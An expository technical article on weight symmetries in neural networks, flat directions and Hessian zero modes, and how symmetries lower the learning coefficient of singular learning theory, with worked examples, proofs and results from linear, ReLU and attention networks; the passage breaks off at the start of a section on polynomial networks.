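# Weight symmetries, flat directions in the loss and the learning coefficient of neural networks

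## Parameters, symmetries and the learning coefficient

A weight symmetry of a neural network is a change to its weights that leaves the function it computes unchanged. One example is swapping two units in the same hidden layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing connections. Other symmetries come in continuous families. A ReLU unit passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero, so multiplying its incoming weights and bias by any positive factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor does not change the network's output. The network's error is constant along such a family on every dataset, so the error has flat directions in weight space that come from the architecture alone.

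The number of parameters is a flawed measure of a trained network's complexity because it includes directions in parameter space that don't change the network's output. Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models with redundant parameters, instead uses the learning coefficient, which falls as redundancy grows. Symmetries are one source of redundancy, and the data and the learned function can create more.

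### Weights, loss and curvature

Call the number of weights D and write w for a setting of all of them. Each setting fixes a function f(x; w) from inputs to outputs, and the rule that takes w to that function is the parameter-function map:

w ↦ f(·; w)

The loss measures how badly the function fits the data. For a network that gives probabilities to outputs, it is the average of minus the log-probability of the correct answer,

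L(w) = −E[log p(y | x, w)],

where E averages over the true source of the data. With only n examples to hand, one uses the average over those, Lₙ(w). Squared error and cross-entropy, the two commonest training losses, both have this form.

The Hessian is the table of second derivatives of the loss,

Hᵢⱼ(w) = ∂²L / ∂wᵢ∂wⱼ,

and it describes how the landscape curves. A direction in which the curvature is zero is a zero mode. At a minimum every flat direction is a zero mode, but the reverse fails: x⁴ has zero curvature at x = 0 and still rises on both sides.

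The Fisher information matrix measures how strongly small changes to the weights alter the predicted probabilities:

I(w) = E[∇log p(y | x, w) ∇log p(y | x, w)ᵀ]

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights, and E averages over inputs and the model's own predictions. The two matrices are equal at the best weights if the model can reproduce the true distribution (Watanabe, 2012, *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*).

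A statistical model is regular if different weights always give different distributions and the Fisher matrix has no zero eigenvalues at any setting of the weights. Otherwise it is singular. Any network with a weight symmetry is singular because it fails the first condition.

### The learning coefficient

Take a solution w₀ and ask what volume of nearby weights does almost as well, with a loss less than ε above the minimum. In a regular model the loss near w₀ is a quadratic bowl, and this volume shrinks like ε^(D/2) as the tolerance ε goes to zero. Half the parameter count is thus the exponent of a volume. In a singular model the exponent can be smaller, and a logarithm can appear beside it:

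V(ε) ~ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient and the positive integer m is its multiplicity. Every loss has such a law, by a theorem that Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) state in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* for any non-negative analytic function (one that equals its own power series near each point). The theorem rests on Hironaka's resolution of singularities, a result in algebraic geometry.

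λ is the global learning coefficient when the volume covers the whole weight space, and the local learning coefficient (LLC) when it covers only a neighbourhood of one solution. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) introduced the LLC for deep networks in *The Local Learning Coefficient*. They interpret it as the approximate number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when an already small tolerance is halved. A regular model with D weights has λ = D/2, so twice the LLC is an effective parameter count.

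Three small losses show how the exponent behaves. Let x and y run from −1 to 1.

For x² + y², the points with loss below ε fill a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so λ = 1 and m = 1, as for any regular model with two parameters.

If the loss is x² and the parameter y has no effect on it, the points with loss below ε form a strip of width 2√ε and length 2. The strip's area is 4√ε, so the learning coefficient λ is 1/2, which is 1/2 less than for the loss x² + y².

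For x²y², the condition is |xy| < √ε, which picks out a cross around the two axes. In the quadrant where both variables are positive, every y qualifies as long as x is below √ε, which gives an area of √ε. Beyond that point y can go up only to √ε/x, and integrating this from √ε to 1 adds √ε · ½ log(1/ε). Over four quadrants the area is

4√ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε)),

so λ = 1/2 again, but m = 2. At ε = 0.0001 the three areas are about 0.0003, 0.04 and 0.22.

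The last case shows why the Hessian is not enough to determine λ. Every second derivative of x²y² vanishes at the origin, so counting curved directions there gives zero, while λ is 1/2. Near (½, 0), the loss is approximately y²/4, with one curved direction and m = 1. The logarithm appears only at the origin, where the two axes cross.

Losses that are single products of powers follow a shortcut. For x^(2k₁) y^(2k₂), λ is the smaller of 1/(2k₁) and 1/(2k₂), and m is 2 if they tie and 1 if they don't. An example in Lau and colleagues' paper, x²y⁴, has λ = 1/4. Hironaka's theorem makes this general, because it guarantees a change of variables that turns any analytic loss into such products locally. The change of variables stretches volume by a factor of the form u₁^h₁ u₂^h₂ ⋯ in the new variables u, up to a positive multiplier, and the formula becomes

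λ = min (hⱼ + 1) / (2kⱼ),

with m the largest number of ties at any one point. Finding the change of variables is the hard part. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, avoid that step for models with two parameters whose loss is locally equivalent to a polynomial. Their algorithm, which they describe as the first deterministic one to compute λ exactly for such models, makes simpler substitutions and then reads λ off a polygon built from the polynomial's exponents. For large networks researchers fall back on sampling estimates.

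Two properties make λ easier to work with than its definition suggests. First, if a loss is a sum of pieces that share no variables, the learning coefficients of the pieces add up. For example, each term of x² + y² contributes ½. Second, λ and m do not depend on the choice of coordinates. Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, invertible change of variables multiplies small volumes by factors that stay between two positive constants, which can change c but not the exponents. Hessian eigenvalues do depend on the coordinates, so rescaling a ReLU unit can make the same function look sharper or flatter.

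### Why λ replaces half the parameter count

Bayesian statisticians compare models by the probability each gives to the observed data, averaged over its possible weights. Minus the logarithm of this average is the free energy,

Fₙ = −log ∫ exp(−n Lₙ(w)) φ(w) dw,

where φ is the prior, the weighting of the weights before any data arrive. A lower free energy means a better model. Watanabe gives its behaviour for large n:

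Fₙ = n Lₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded random term

The first term measures fit, and the second is a penalty for complexity. A rough argument explains the penalty. With n examples, weights whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum are hard to distinguish from the best ones. These weights occupy a volume V(1/n), and −log V(1/n) is λ log n − (m − 1) log log n, up to a constant.

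For a regular model, λ = D/2 and m = 1, and the formula reduces to the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), whose penalty is (D/2) log n. For a singular model, the BIC overstates the penalty by (D/2 − λ) log n to leading order. With a million examples, log n is about 13.8, so each idle parameter of the kind in the strip example adds 6.9 too much to the penalty, which is equivalent to making the data a thousand times less probable. Adding twenty idle parameters to a model would make the BIC favour the original by a factor of 10⁶⁰, although the two make the same predictions. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues give this overstatement as the reason that classical criteria select the wrong model in settings such as deep learning.

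The learning coefficient λ also appears in results on prediction and compression. Ferry, Monod and Yano (2026), in *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation*, recall Watanabe's result that the expected error of Bayesian prediction on new data, measured as a divergence from the truth, is λ/n to leading order. Urdshals and colleagues construct a code whose excess length over the ideal code is λ log n − (m − 1) log log n, up to a bounded term.

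These theorems need independent samples, an analytic log-likelihood and a technical condition on its variance. A ReLU is not analytic at zero, where it has a kink, so ReLU networks may not meet the second condition. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the variance condition is for real data. They also derive a local version of the free-energy formula, with the LLC in place of λ, assuming that no equally good solution near w₀ is more degenerate than w₀.

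### Orbits and stabilisers

A group is a collection of transformations that one can compose and undo. It acts on the weights if each member g sends every setting w to a setting g·w, the identity moves nothing, and applying h and then g is the same as applying the single member gh. The action is an architecture-wide symmetry if

f(x; g·w) = f(x; w)

for every g, every w and every input x. Other names in the literature are "generic symmetry" and "gauge symmetry". The condition is strict. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, separate symmetries of the model from symmetries of the loss: every symmetry of the model preserves the loss, but a transformation can preserve the loss, for one dataset or for all, and still change the function.

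The smallest useful example is a network with two weights in a row, f(x) = abx. For any nonzero number g, the change

(a, b) → (ga, b/g)

keeps the product ab fixed. The orbit of a point is everything the group can reach from it. From (2, 3) that is the hyperbola ab = 6, a curve, so the orbit dimension is 1. The stabiliser of a point is the set of group members that leave the point where it is. At (2, 3) only g = 1 does so, and the action there is free. At (0, 0) every g does, and the orbit is a single point. The dimensions of orbit and stabiliser always add up to the dimension of the group, here 1 + 0 on the hyperbola and 0 + 1 at the origin. For local purposes a stabiliser made of isolated members counts as free, since it takes nothing from the orbit's dimension.

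Suppose the model is y = abx and the true relation is y = cx plus noise. Up to constants, the loss is (ab − c)². If c = 1, we can use u = ab − 1 as a coordinate near any solution, with a second coordinate along the hyperbola ab = 1. The loss is then u², which doesn't depend on the second coordinate, so the low-loss region is a strip around the hyperbola. The learning coefficient λ is therefore 1/2 instead of 1, the value for a regular two-parameter model. If c = 0, the loss is a²b², and its zeros form a cross made of the two axes. At the origin, the multiplicity m is 2 and the orbit of the rescaling symmetry is a single point.

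Attention heads have the same structure on a larger scale. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, represents each token of text by a vector of d numbers, and an attention head scores how relevant token j is to token i by

xᵢᵀ A Bᵀ xⱼ / √k,

where the query matrix A and the key matrix B both have d rows and k columns, with k usually much smaller than d. The weights enter only through the product C = ABᵀ. For any invertible k-by-k matrix ξ, replace A by Aξ and B by Bξ^(−T), the inverse transpose. The product becomes Aξξ⁻¹Bᵀ, which is C again. With d = k = 1 this is the pair (a, b).

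If the columns of A are linearly independent, Aξ = A only when ξ is the identity, so the action is free and the orbit has k² dimensions. When C has rank k, every pair of matrices with product C lies on this orbit, as Ferry and colleagues show for low-rank adaptation, a fine-tuning method that uses the same kind of product. The two matrices have 2dk weights in total, and subtracting the orbit dimension gives a symmetry-reduced count of 2dk − k². For d = 768 and k = 64, there are 98,304 weights and 4,096 symmetry directions, which gives a reduced count of 94,208.

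### The main symmetries

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the known symmetries of common architectures. An attention head has a second invertible change of basis, between its value and output matrices, and whole heads can be swapped just as hidden units can. The rotation in the table below acts on the residual stream, the shared vector per token that all of a transformer's layers read from and add to. *SliceGPT*, a 2024 paper on compressing language models, relies on the theorem that rotating this shared space throughout the network leaves the output unchanged if the normalisation between layers is RMSNorm, whose scaling factor depends only on the vector's length. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) adds that RMSNorm's adjustable gains must first be moved into the next weight matrix.

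| Symmetry | Change to the weights | Size | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU rescaling | Multiply a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by it | 1 dimension per hidden unit | Continuous |
| Invertible change of basis between multiplied matrices | A → Aξ, B → Bξ^(−T) | k² dimensions per product | Continuous |
| Rotation of a shared internal space | Apply one rotation in every matrix that reads from or writes to the space | d(d − 1)/2 dimensions per network | Continuous |
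| Permutation | Reorder h units along with their connections | h! arrangements | Discrete |
| Sign flip | Reverse the sign of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights | 2^h combinations for h units | Discrete |

The sizes are for weights in general position. A continuous symmetry turns a solution into a curve or surface of solutions, while a discrete symmetry makes separate copies of it and adds no flat direction.

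Zhao and colleagues attribute "a significant portion" of the redundancy in network weights to symmetry. But Dong and Cheng (2026) point out in *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* that the set of weights that compute one function can be larger than an orbit. In the two-weight network, for example, the zero function corresponds to both axes, which consist of three orbits: each axis without the origin, and the origin itself. One way to measure how much of a network's degeneracy the architecture-wide symmetries explain is to compare the symmetry-reduced parameter count with the effective parameter count, 2λ. The two would be equal if a solution had no other degeneracy, so any amount by which 2λ falls short must be due to degeneracy that those symmetries don't explain.

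## How a continuous symmetry produces flat directions

The symmetry-reduced count subtracts one parameter for each independent direction of an orbit, because the loss is constant along the orbit. But the Hessian measures curvature along straight lines, and an orbit is usually curved. A straight line tangent to the orbit soon leaves it, so the loss can change along the line. The first two derivatives of the loss show when an orbit direction is still a zero mode.

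### Derivatives along an orbit

Take a family of symmetries gₛ that depends smoothly on a number s, with g₀ the identity. The velocity at which w starts to move along its orbit is

ξ(w) = d/ds (gₛ·w) at s = 0.

This gives a vector ξ at every weight setting, tangent to the orbit through that setting. In the two-weight network f(x) = abx, gₛ multiplies a by eˢ and b by e⁻ˢ, so ξ = (a, −b).

The symmetry means that L(gₛ·w) = L(w) for every s. Differentiating with respect to s at s = 0 gives

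∇L · ξ = 0.

The gradient is thus perpendicular to the orbit at every weight setting, which is also why training with very small steps conserves certain combinations of weights. Because the equation holds for all w, we can differentiate it again, this time with respect to w:

Hξ + (Dξ)ᵀ∇L = 0,

where Dξ is the matrix of derivatives ∂ξᵢ/∂wⱼ. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, derive both identities for any differentiable symmetry of the loss.

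At a critical point the gradient is zero, so Hξ = 0, and ξ is a zero mode unless it is itself zero. Away from critical points, Hξ equals −(Dξ)ᵀ∇L, which usually isn't zero. Multiplying by ξ shows where the leftover curvature comes from:

ξᵀHξ = −∇L · (Dξ)ξ.

The vector (Dξ)ξ is the acceleration of the path gₛ·w and measures how the orbit bends. The loss is constant along the orbit, so where the gradient is nonzero, the loss curves up along the straight tangent if the orbit bends downhill, and down if it bends uphill.

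Some orbits don't bend at all. The softmax function turns a list of scores into probabilities, and adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Adding a constant to all the biases just before a softmax is therefore a symmetry whose ξ is the same everywhere. Its Dξ is zero, and Kunin and colleagues conclude that ξ is a zero mode at every weight setting. They contrast this with batch normalisation, which divides a unit's input by its standard deviation over a batch of examples, so that rescaling the unit's incoming weights and bias has no effect. If v denotes those weights, the identity becomes Hv = −∂L/∂v, with zeros filled in for all other weights. For ReLU rescaling, ξ consists of the incoming weights and bias together with minus the outgoing weights, and the gradient term is again zero only at critical points. (The second identity needs a loss with second derivatives,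 so it doesn't apply at the kinks of a ReLU network.)

For the loss L = (ab − 1)², the gradient and Hessian are

∇L = 2(ab − 1)(b, a)

H = [[2b², 4ab − 2], [4ab − 2, 2a²]].

At the minimum (1, 1), all four entries of H are 2. The eigenvalues are 4, in the direction (1, 1), and 0, in the direction (1, −1), which is ξ. At (2, 1), the gradient is (2, 4) and the Hessian is [[2, 6], [6, 8]], with eigenvalues of about 11.7 and −1.7. The Hessian has no zero mode there, even though the loss equals 1 all along the orbit ab = 2. With ξ = (2, −1), Hξ is (−2, 4) and (Dξ)ᵀ∇L is (2, −4), so the two terms cancel, as the identity requires. The origin is also a critical point, but ξ vanishes there, so the symmetry gives no zero mode, and the Hessian's eigenvalues are 2 and −2.

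The Fisher matrix behaves more simply. An architecture-wide symmetry leaves log p(y | x, w) unchanged for every x and y, not merely on average, so each gradient ∇log p is perpendicular to ξ. Multiplying the Fisher matrix by ξ then gives

I(w)ξ = E[∇log p (∇log p · ξ)] = 0

at every weight setting, whether or not it is a critical point. For y = abx plus noise of variance 1, with inputs whose mean square is 1, the Fisher matrix is (b, a)ᵀ(b, a). At (2, 1) this is [[1, 2], [2, 4]], which sends (2, −1) to zero even though the Hessian doesn't.

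Symmetry alone does not guarantee that every flat direction lies along the orbit, since other directions may also leave the function unchanged to first order. Dong and Cheng call a weight setting of a shallow network regular if only the orbit directions do this and the stabiliser is discrete. Typical exceptions are settings where a unit has zero weights or two units compute the same feature. For transformers, *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* describes the same degeneracy in the Fisher–Rao metric, which uses the Fisher matrix to measure distances between weight settings.

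### Straight scans and curved orbits

A zero mode guarantees only that the second derivative is zero. Starting from (1, 1), move along the tangent (1, −1) to the point (1 + t, 1 − t). The product of the weights is 1 − t², and the loss is

(1 − t² − 1)² = t⁴.

The loss is zero on the orbit through (1, 1), which consists of the points (1 + t, 1/(1 + t)). Since 1/(1 + t) = 1 − t + t² − ⋯, the tangent line (1 + t, 1 − t) is about t² away from the orbit. The loss grows as the square of the distance from the orbit, so along this line it grows as t⁴.

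Anyone who scans the loss along the straight line could therefore mistake a symmetry for a higher-order singularity. They would infer a learning coefficient of 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 from one quadratic and one quartic direction, as for x² + y⁴. The true value for (ab − 1)² at (1, 1) is 1/2. Mistaking the bend for a real rise in the loss thus adds 1/4 to λ, or half a parameter to the effective count.

This problem arises in a method for trained networks from *Measuring Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026). The method starts from the trained weights w₀, moves along a direction u, and computes uᵀI(w₀ + tu)u. If the model's divergence from the truth grows like t^(2k), this quantity grows like t^(2(k−1)), so its slope on a log-log plot gives the order k. The choice of direction matters a good deal even for a real singularity. On a transformer block where the theoretical order was 2, the method gave 1.95,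 while a scan along a single weight's axis gave 1.26.

Along the tangent at (1, 1) in the two-weight network, the quantity is 4t². Its slope of 2 gives k = 2, even though the direction is only a symmetry. Shirodkar recognises that a curved orbit can look like a direction of finite order in this way, and uses the size of the Fisher value as well as the slope to tell the cases apart. But the size has to be compared with a reference. If the true function is zero, scanning from the origin along (1, 1) also gives 4t², and the singularity there is real. The two cases differ in the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix, which is 2 at (1, 1) and 0 at the origin. For a known symmetry, it is safer to follow the orbit itself, because the function doesn't change along it.

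### Tangent directions of the query-key product

In an attention head, the change of basis that takes A to AG and B to BG^(−T) keeps the query-key product C = ABᵀ fixed. For G close to the identity, write G = I + tX, where X is any k-by-k matrix. The inverse of G is I − tX up to terms of order t², so to first order the changes are

δA = AX, δB = −BXᵀ.

The resulting first-order change in C is

δA Bᵀ + A δBᵀ = AXBᵀ − AXBᵀ = 0.

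If A has linearly independent columns, AX = 0 only when X = 0, so the k² entries of X give k² independent directions along the orbit. *Symmetries and Singularities* (Varadarajan, More and colleagues, 2026) shows that when both A and B have rank k, no other direction leaves C unchanged to first order. It also notes that these directions lie in the kernel of the Fisher matrix.

A straight step of full length t along such a direction gives

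A(I + tX)(I − tX)Bᵀ = C − t²AX²Bᵀ.

As in the two-weight network, the product changes by an amount of order t², and the loss at a regular minimum can rise like t⁴. For some of the k² flat directions at a minimum, however, X² = 0 and the line stays on the orbit, so the loss is constant along it. For example, adding t times one column of A to another, and making the matching subtraction in B, leaves the product unchanged for any t.

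The value and output matrices have a symmetry of the same kind. For an attention layer with a single head as wide as the layer, da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, count 4d² weights and 2d² symmetry directions, which makes half of the weights redundant. The share is much lower in the usual arrangement of H heads, each of width d/H. Each head has 2(d/H)² symmetry directions, so the layer has 2d²/H in total, equal to 1/(2H) of the number of weights. With d = 768 and twelve heads, there are 98,304 directions and 2,359,296 weights, a share of about 4%.

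### Zero modes in linear networks

Linear networks multiply the input by a series of weight matrices with no activation function in between. The rank of their Hessian (the number of non-zero eigenvalues) can be calculated without using symmetry, which gives an independent check on these counts. *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps* (Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann, 2021) calculates the rank for squared error by splitting the Hessian into two parts, one built from the first derivatives of the network's outputs and the other weighted by the network's errors, so that it vanishes when the errors are all zero.

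Suppose the inputs span r dimensions, there are K outputs, and q is the smallest of r, K and the widths of the hidden layers. Singh and colleagues prove that the first part has rank

q(r + K − q)

if every weight matrix has the highest rank its shape allows. For the whole Hessian away from a minimum they prove an upper bound, and find in experiments that the rank is

2qM − Lq² + q(r + K),

where L is the number of weight matrices and M the total number of hidden units. They checked the formulas by computing complete Hessians at 64-bit precision, for small networks on standard image datasets, with the images shrunk to 64 inputs. The predictions matched exactly.

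Suppose a network has one hidden layer of h units, no wider than the input or the output, and its inputs span all d dimensions. With K outputs, it has h(d + K) weights. At a minimum with zero error, the Hessian has rank h(d + K − h), which leaves h² zero modes, one for each independent direction in a change of basis of the hidden layer. At a random starting point, the second formula gives a rank of h(d + K), which leaves no zero modes. With ten inputs, ten outputs and four hidden units, the 80 weights have 16 zero modes at the minimum and none at the start. The symmetry is the same at both points, but it produces zero modes only at the minimum, where the gradient is zero.

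The agreement also holds for deeper networks. If all L matrices are n by n, there are Ln² weights, and the Hessian has rank n² at a zero-error minimum. The other (L − 1)n² directions are zero modes, which correspond to one n-by-n change of basis between each pair of neighbouring matrices.

In networks of other shapes, the change of basis accounts for only a small part of the flatness. A network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs, typical sizes for a small digit classifier, has 79,400 weights. At a zero-error minimum, its Hessian has rank 7,840 and 71,560 zero modes. A change of basis in the hidden layer accounts for 10,000 of them. Most of the others arise because the ten outputs depend on only ten directions of the hidden layer's 100-dimensional space, so the first matrix can change in the other 90 directions without affecting the output. This freedom doesn't depend on the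 dataset, but it isn't on the usual list of symmetries, so counting the zero modes from known symmetries gives only a lower limit on the total.

For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, Singh and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on the inputs, the Hessian at a minimum has at least one zero mode for each active hidden unit, as the rescaling symmetry requires. Many more eigenvalues are tiny but not exactly zero. In a ReLU network with hidden layers of 30 and 20 units, they kept only as many eigenvectors as the formula for linear networks allows and still reproduced the Hessian with an error of 0.002%. A numerical count of near-zero eigenvalues can therefore greatly exceed the number of exact symmetry directions.

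### Sharpness changes along an orbit

The sharpness of a minimum is how quickly the loss rises around it. Common measures are the Hessian's largest eigenvalue and its trace, which is the sum of its eigenvalues. Since the 1990s, researchers have suggested that networks at flat minima generalise better to new data. Symmetries make this claim hard to state precisely, because sharpness can change along an orbit while the network's function stays the same.

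If a symmetry multiplies the weights by an invertible matrix T, differentiating L(Tw) = L(w) twice gives

H(Tw) = T^(−T) H(w) T⁻¹.

The Hessian has the same number of zero eigenvalues at w and Tw, but its non-zero eigenvalues can differ. For the loss (ab − 1)², the non-zero eigenvalue at (α, 1/α) is 2(α² + 1/α²). It is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1), though both networks compute f(x) = x. The eigenvalue is larger at (10, 0.1) because changing b by δ changes the product ab by 10δ there, compared with δ at (1, 1).

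In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used this observation to argue generally against the usual definitions of flatness. They prove that for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, any minimum with a non-zero Hessian has an equivalent minimum whose largest eigenvalue is arbitrarily large. In deeper networks, rescaling can enlarge many eigenvalues at once. They also show that the connected low-loss region has infinite volume at every minimum where neither layer's weights are all zero, so measuring flatness by that volume doesn't help. In the two-weight example, the region where (ab − 1)² < ε lies between two hyperbolas, and its area grows without limit as a increases. The local learning coefficient avoids this problem by measuring volume within a bounded neighbourhood and using only the exponent that describes how that volume scales with ε.

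The argument is about which minima exist, not which ones training finds. Dinh and colleagues acknowledge that the minima found by standard training tend to be flatter when they generalise well. A useful measure of sharpness would have to preserve any such relationship and give equivalent networks the same value.

Adaptive sharpness, introduced in 2021, scales the allowed change in each weight by the weight's size. This corrects for ReLU rescaling but not for the k² directions of a query-key product, and earlier work had found that adaptive sharpness correlated only inconsistently with generalisation in transformers. The geodesic sharpness of da Silva and colleagues accounts for this larger symmetry. They measure small changes with a metric that gives the same length everywhere on an orbit, and consider only changes perpendicular to the orbit. They then move along geodesics, the straightest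 possible paths under that metric, and record the largest rise in loss within a fixed radius. For attention, they have no exact formula for the geodesics, so they use a second-order approximation. Its first-order term alone gives adaptive sharpness, and geodesic sharpness adds a correction for the bending of the path.

They tested the measure by comparing it with the generalisation gap, the difference between test and training performance, in three groups of models. The first was 50 small "diagonal" networks, in which each input's coefficient is a product of two weights. The second was 72 image classifiers fine-tuned on ImageNet from the vision model CLIP, and the third was 35 versions of the language model BERT fine-tuned on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. They computed sharpness on 2,048 training images for the CLIP models and 1,024 training examples for BERT.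 The table gives Kendall rank correlations with the gap, which run from −1 to 1, for adaptive sharpness and for geodesic sharpness under two metrics.

| Models | Adaptive | Geodesic, invariant metric | Geodesic, mixed metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 diagonal networks | −0.68 | −0.83 | −0.86 |
| 72 CLIP models, ImageNet | −0.41 | −0.71 | −0.70 |
| 35 BERT models, MNLI | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

Geodesic sharpness has the stronger correlation in all three groups, whichever metric is used. The BERT result is the least secure, because 35 independent models with no real relationship between sharpness and generalisation would give correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.12 by chance. The CLIP result is much clearer, but the correlation is negative, meaning that sharper models had smaller generalisation gaps, which goes against the flat-minima hypothesis. Flatter models did better only in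 the BERT group. Da Silva and colleagues don't know why the sign changes between tasks, and say that this limits the measure's use for prediction. Correcting for symmetry makes the relationship between sharpness and generalisation easier to detect, but choosing between models by their sharpness would still require knowing the sign for the given task.

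## Why a free symmetry lowers the learning coefficient by half its orbit dimension

An orbit is usually curved, so the effect of its symmetry on λ is easiest to find in coordinates that follow the orbit. In these coordinates the loss doesn't depend on the position along the orbit, so the problem has one fewer variable for each independent orbit direction. The half comes from regular models, where each variable adds 1/2 to λ.

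### Coordinates that follow the orbit

Let θ be a local minimum of the loss L of a network with D weights. Suppose that a group of dimension g acts smoothly on the weights near θ and leaves the loss unchanged, and that the stabiliser of θ is discrete. Then there are coordinates (a, z) near θ, with g numbers in a and D − g in z, for which

L(a, z) = ℓ(z).

The function ℓ is the reduced loss. It has the same learning coefficient and multiplicity at z = 0 as L has at θ.

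The proof first shows that the orbit has g independent directions at θ. Each of the g independent directions at the group's identity gives a velocity vector ξ at θ. If these vectors were linearly dependent, some nontrivial combination of them would be zero, and the corresponding continuous family of symmetries would leave θ fixed. The stabiliser would then contain that family, contradicting the assumption that it is discrete.

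Next, choose a flat slice through θ with D − g dimensions, whose directions together with the vectors ξ span the whole weight space. Write s(z) for the point of the slice with coordinates z, and gₐ for the symmetry near the identity with coordinates a. The map

Φ(a, z) = gₐ · s(z)

starts at a point of the slice and moves it along its orbit. At θ, the derivative of Φ sends the a-directions to the vectors ξ and the z-directions to the directions of the slice. These are D independent vectors, so the derivative is invertible, and by the inverse function theorem (a, z) are valid coordinates near θ. The symmetry then gives L(gₐ · s(z)) = L(s(z)), which depends only on z.

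It remains to integrate out a. Measure the loss from its minimum, and let a range over a small ball Q. The low-loss volume is

V(ε) = ∫ over ℓ(z) < ε ∫ over Q |det DΦ(a, z)| da dz.

The determinant is continuous and isn't zero at θ, so it stays between two positive constants c₁ and c₂ nearby. If v(ε) is the volume in z where ℓ(z) < ε, then

c₁ vol(Q) v(ε) ≤ V(ε) ≤ c₂ vol(Q) v(ε).

None of these constants depends on ε, so V and v have the same exponent λ and the same m.

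For the two-weight loss (ab − 1)² at (1, 1), we can take the diagonal as the slice and let s be the position along the orbit:

(a, b) = (eˢ(1 + z), e⁻ˢ(1 + z)).

The loss becomes ((1 + z)² − 1)², which doesn't depend on s and is close to 4z² for small z. The Jacobian determinant is 2(1 + z). For s between −A and A, the area where the loss is below ε is exactly 4A√ε when ε is below 1. The exponent of ε is therefore 1/2, and the length of the orbit affects only the constant factor.

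### The ceiling on λ

A smooth loss rises at most quadratically from a local minimum, so all weights within some multiple of √ε of the minimum have a loss below ε. Therefore, λ can't exceed half the number of variables. This upper bound is D/2 for the original loss and (D − g)/2 for the reduced loss, so the symmetry lowers it by g/2.

λ equals its new upper bound, (D − g)/2, with m = 1, if the Hessian of the reduced loss ℓ has no zero eigenvalues. This follows from a result that Lin (2010) proves in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals* for any analytic function with a full-rank Hessian at its minimum. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the same formula with "free" parameters in place of orbit directions, provided every remaining parameter contributes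 a quadratic term to the loss.

One of Lin's examples models a 3-by-3 table of 132 schizophrenia patients, classified by recovery time and by how often relatives visited. The model has nine parameters and treats the table as a mixture of two simpler ones, so the table is a product of a 3-by-2 and a 2-by-3 matrix. Changes of basis between the matrices form a four-dimensional group, but only two of those dimensions keep the probabilities summing to one. The upper bound on λ is therefore (9 − 2)/2 = 7/2, which equals the exact value Lin calculates at the best-fitting probabilities.

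The exact log-probability of the data, averaged over the parameters, is −273.19. The BIC, which uses 9/2, gives −280.80. Replacing 9/2 with 7/2 to account for the symmetry gives −275.92, which removes about two-thirds of the error. The remaining error is consistent with the bounded term that the free-energy formula leaves unspecified. Lin's calculation treats the fitted probabilities as the true ones, which Lin admits is simplistic.

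### When the reduced loss lacks curvature

Let N = D − g be the number of parameters left after removing the symmetry directions, and suppose the Hessian of the reduced loss has rank r < N. We can rotate the coordinates so that z = (u, v), where the loss curves upwards in the r directions u and has zero curvature in the N − r directions v.

The Taylor series of ℓ then has no terms of second order in v alone. It has none of third order either, because a cubic term changes sign with v and would take the loss below its minimum. Mixed terms such as uv² are at most (u² + v⁴)/2 in size. For some constant C, then,

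ℓ(u, v) ≤ C(|u|² + |v|⁴)

near the minimum. The loss is below ε whenever |u|² and |v|⁴ are both less than ε/(2C). These points fill a volume proportional to

ε^(r/2) · ε^((N−r)/4) = ε^((N+r)/4),

and so

λ ≤ (N + r)/4.

Lin proves an equivalent bound for sums of squares by a different method, using a polyhedron built from the exponents in the Taylor series. There is also a lower bound of r/2 on λ. For each fixed v the loss still curves upwards in u, so the low-loss values of u occupy a volume of at most a constant times ε^(r/2).

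Each direction without curvature in the reduced loss thus lowers the upper bound by 1/4, compared with 1/2 for each symmetry direction. The difference arises because the loss is exactly constant along the orbit, whereas it can still rise quartically along a direction with zero curvature. Applying the bound to all D weights without first removing the symmetry would give D/2 − g/4 in the best-behaved case, missing half of the g/2 reduction due to the symmetry.

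The two bounds can be far apart. In the earlier linear network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs, the change of basis in the hidden layer lowers the upper bound from 39,700 to 34,700. But the Hessian at a zero-error minimum has rank 7,840, so λ lies between 3,920 and 19,310. If both weight matrices have full rank, λ is exactly 3,920, because the 7,840 entries of their product can serve as coordinates and the loss does not depend on the other coordinates.

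### Good parameters, cusps and nodes

Polynomial networks are one family where the conditions for reaching the ceiling are known in detail. They have no biases, and their activation function raises its input to a fixed whole-number power p. Multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights by t and dividing its outgoing weights by tᵖ leaves the network's function unchanged. These rescalings give the symmetry group one dimension per hidden unit, and the group also includes permutations of hidden units.

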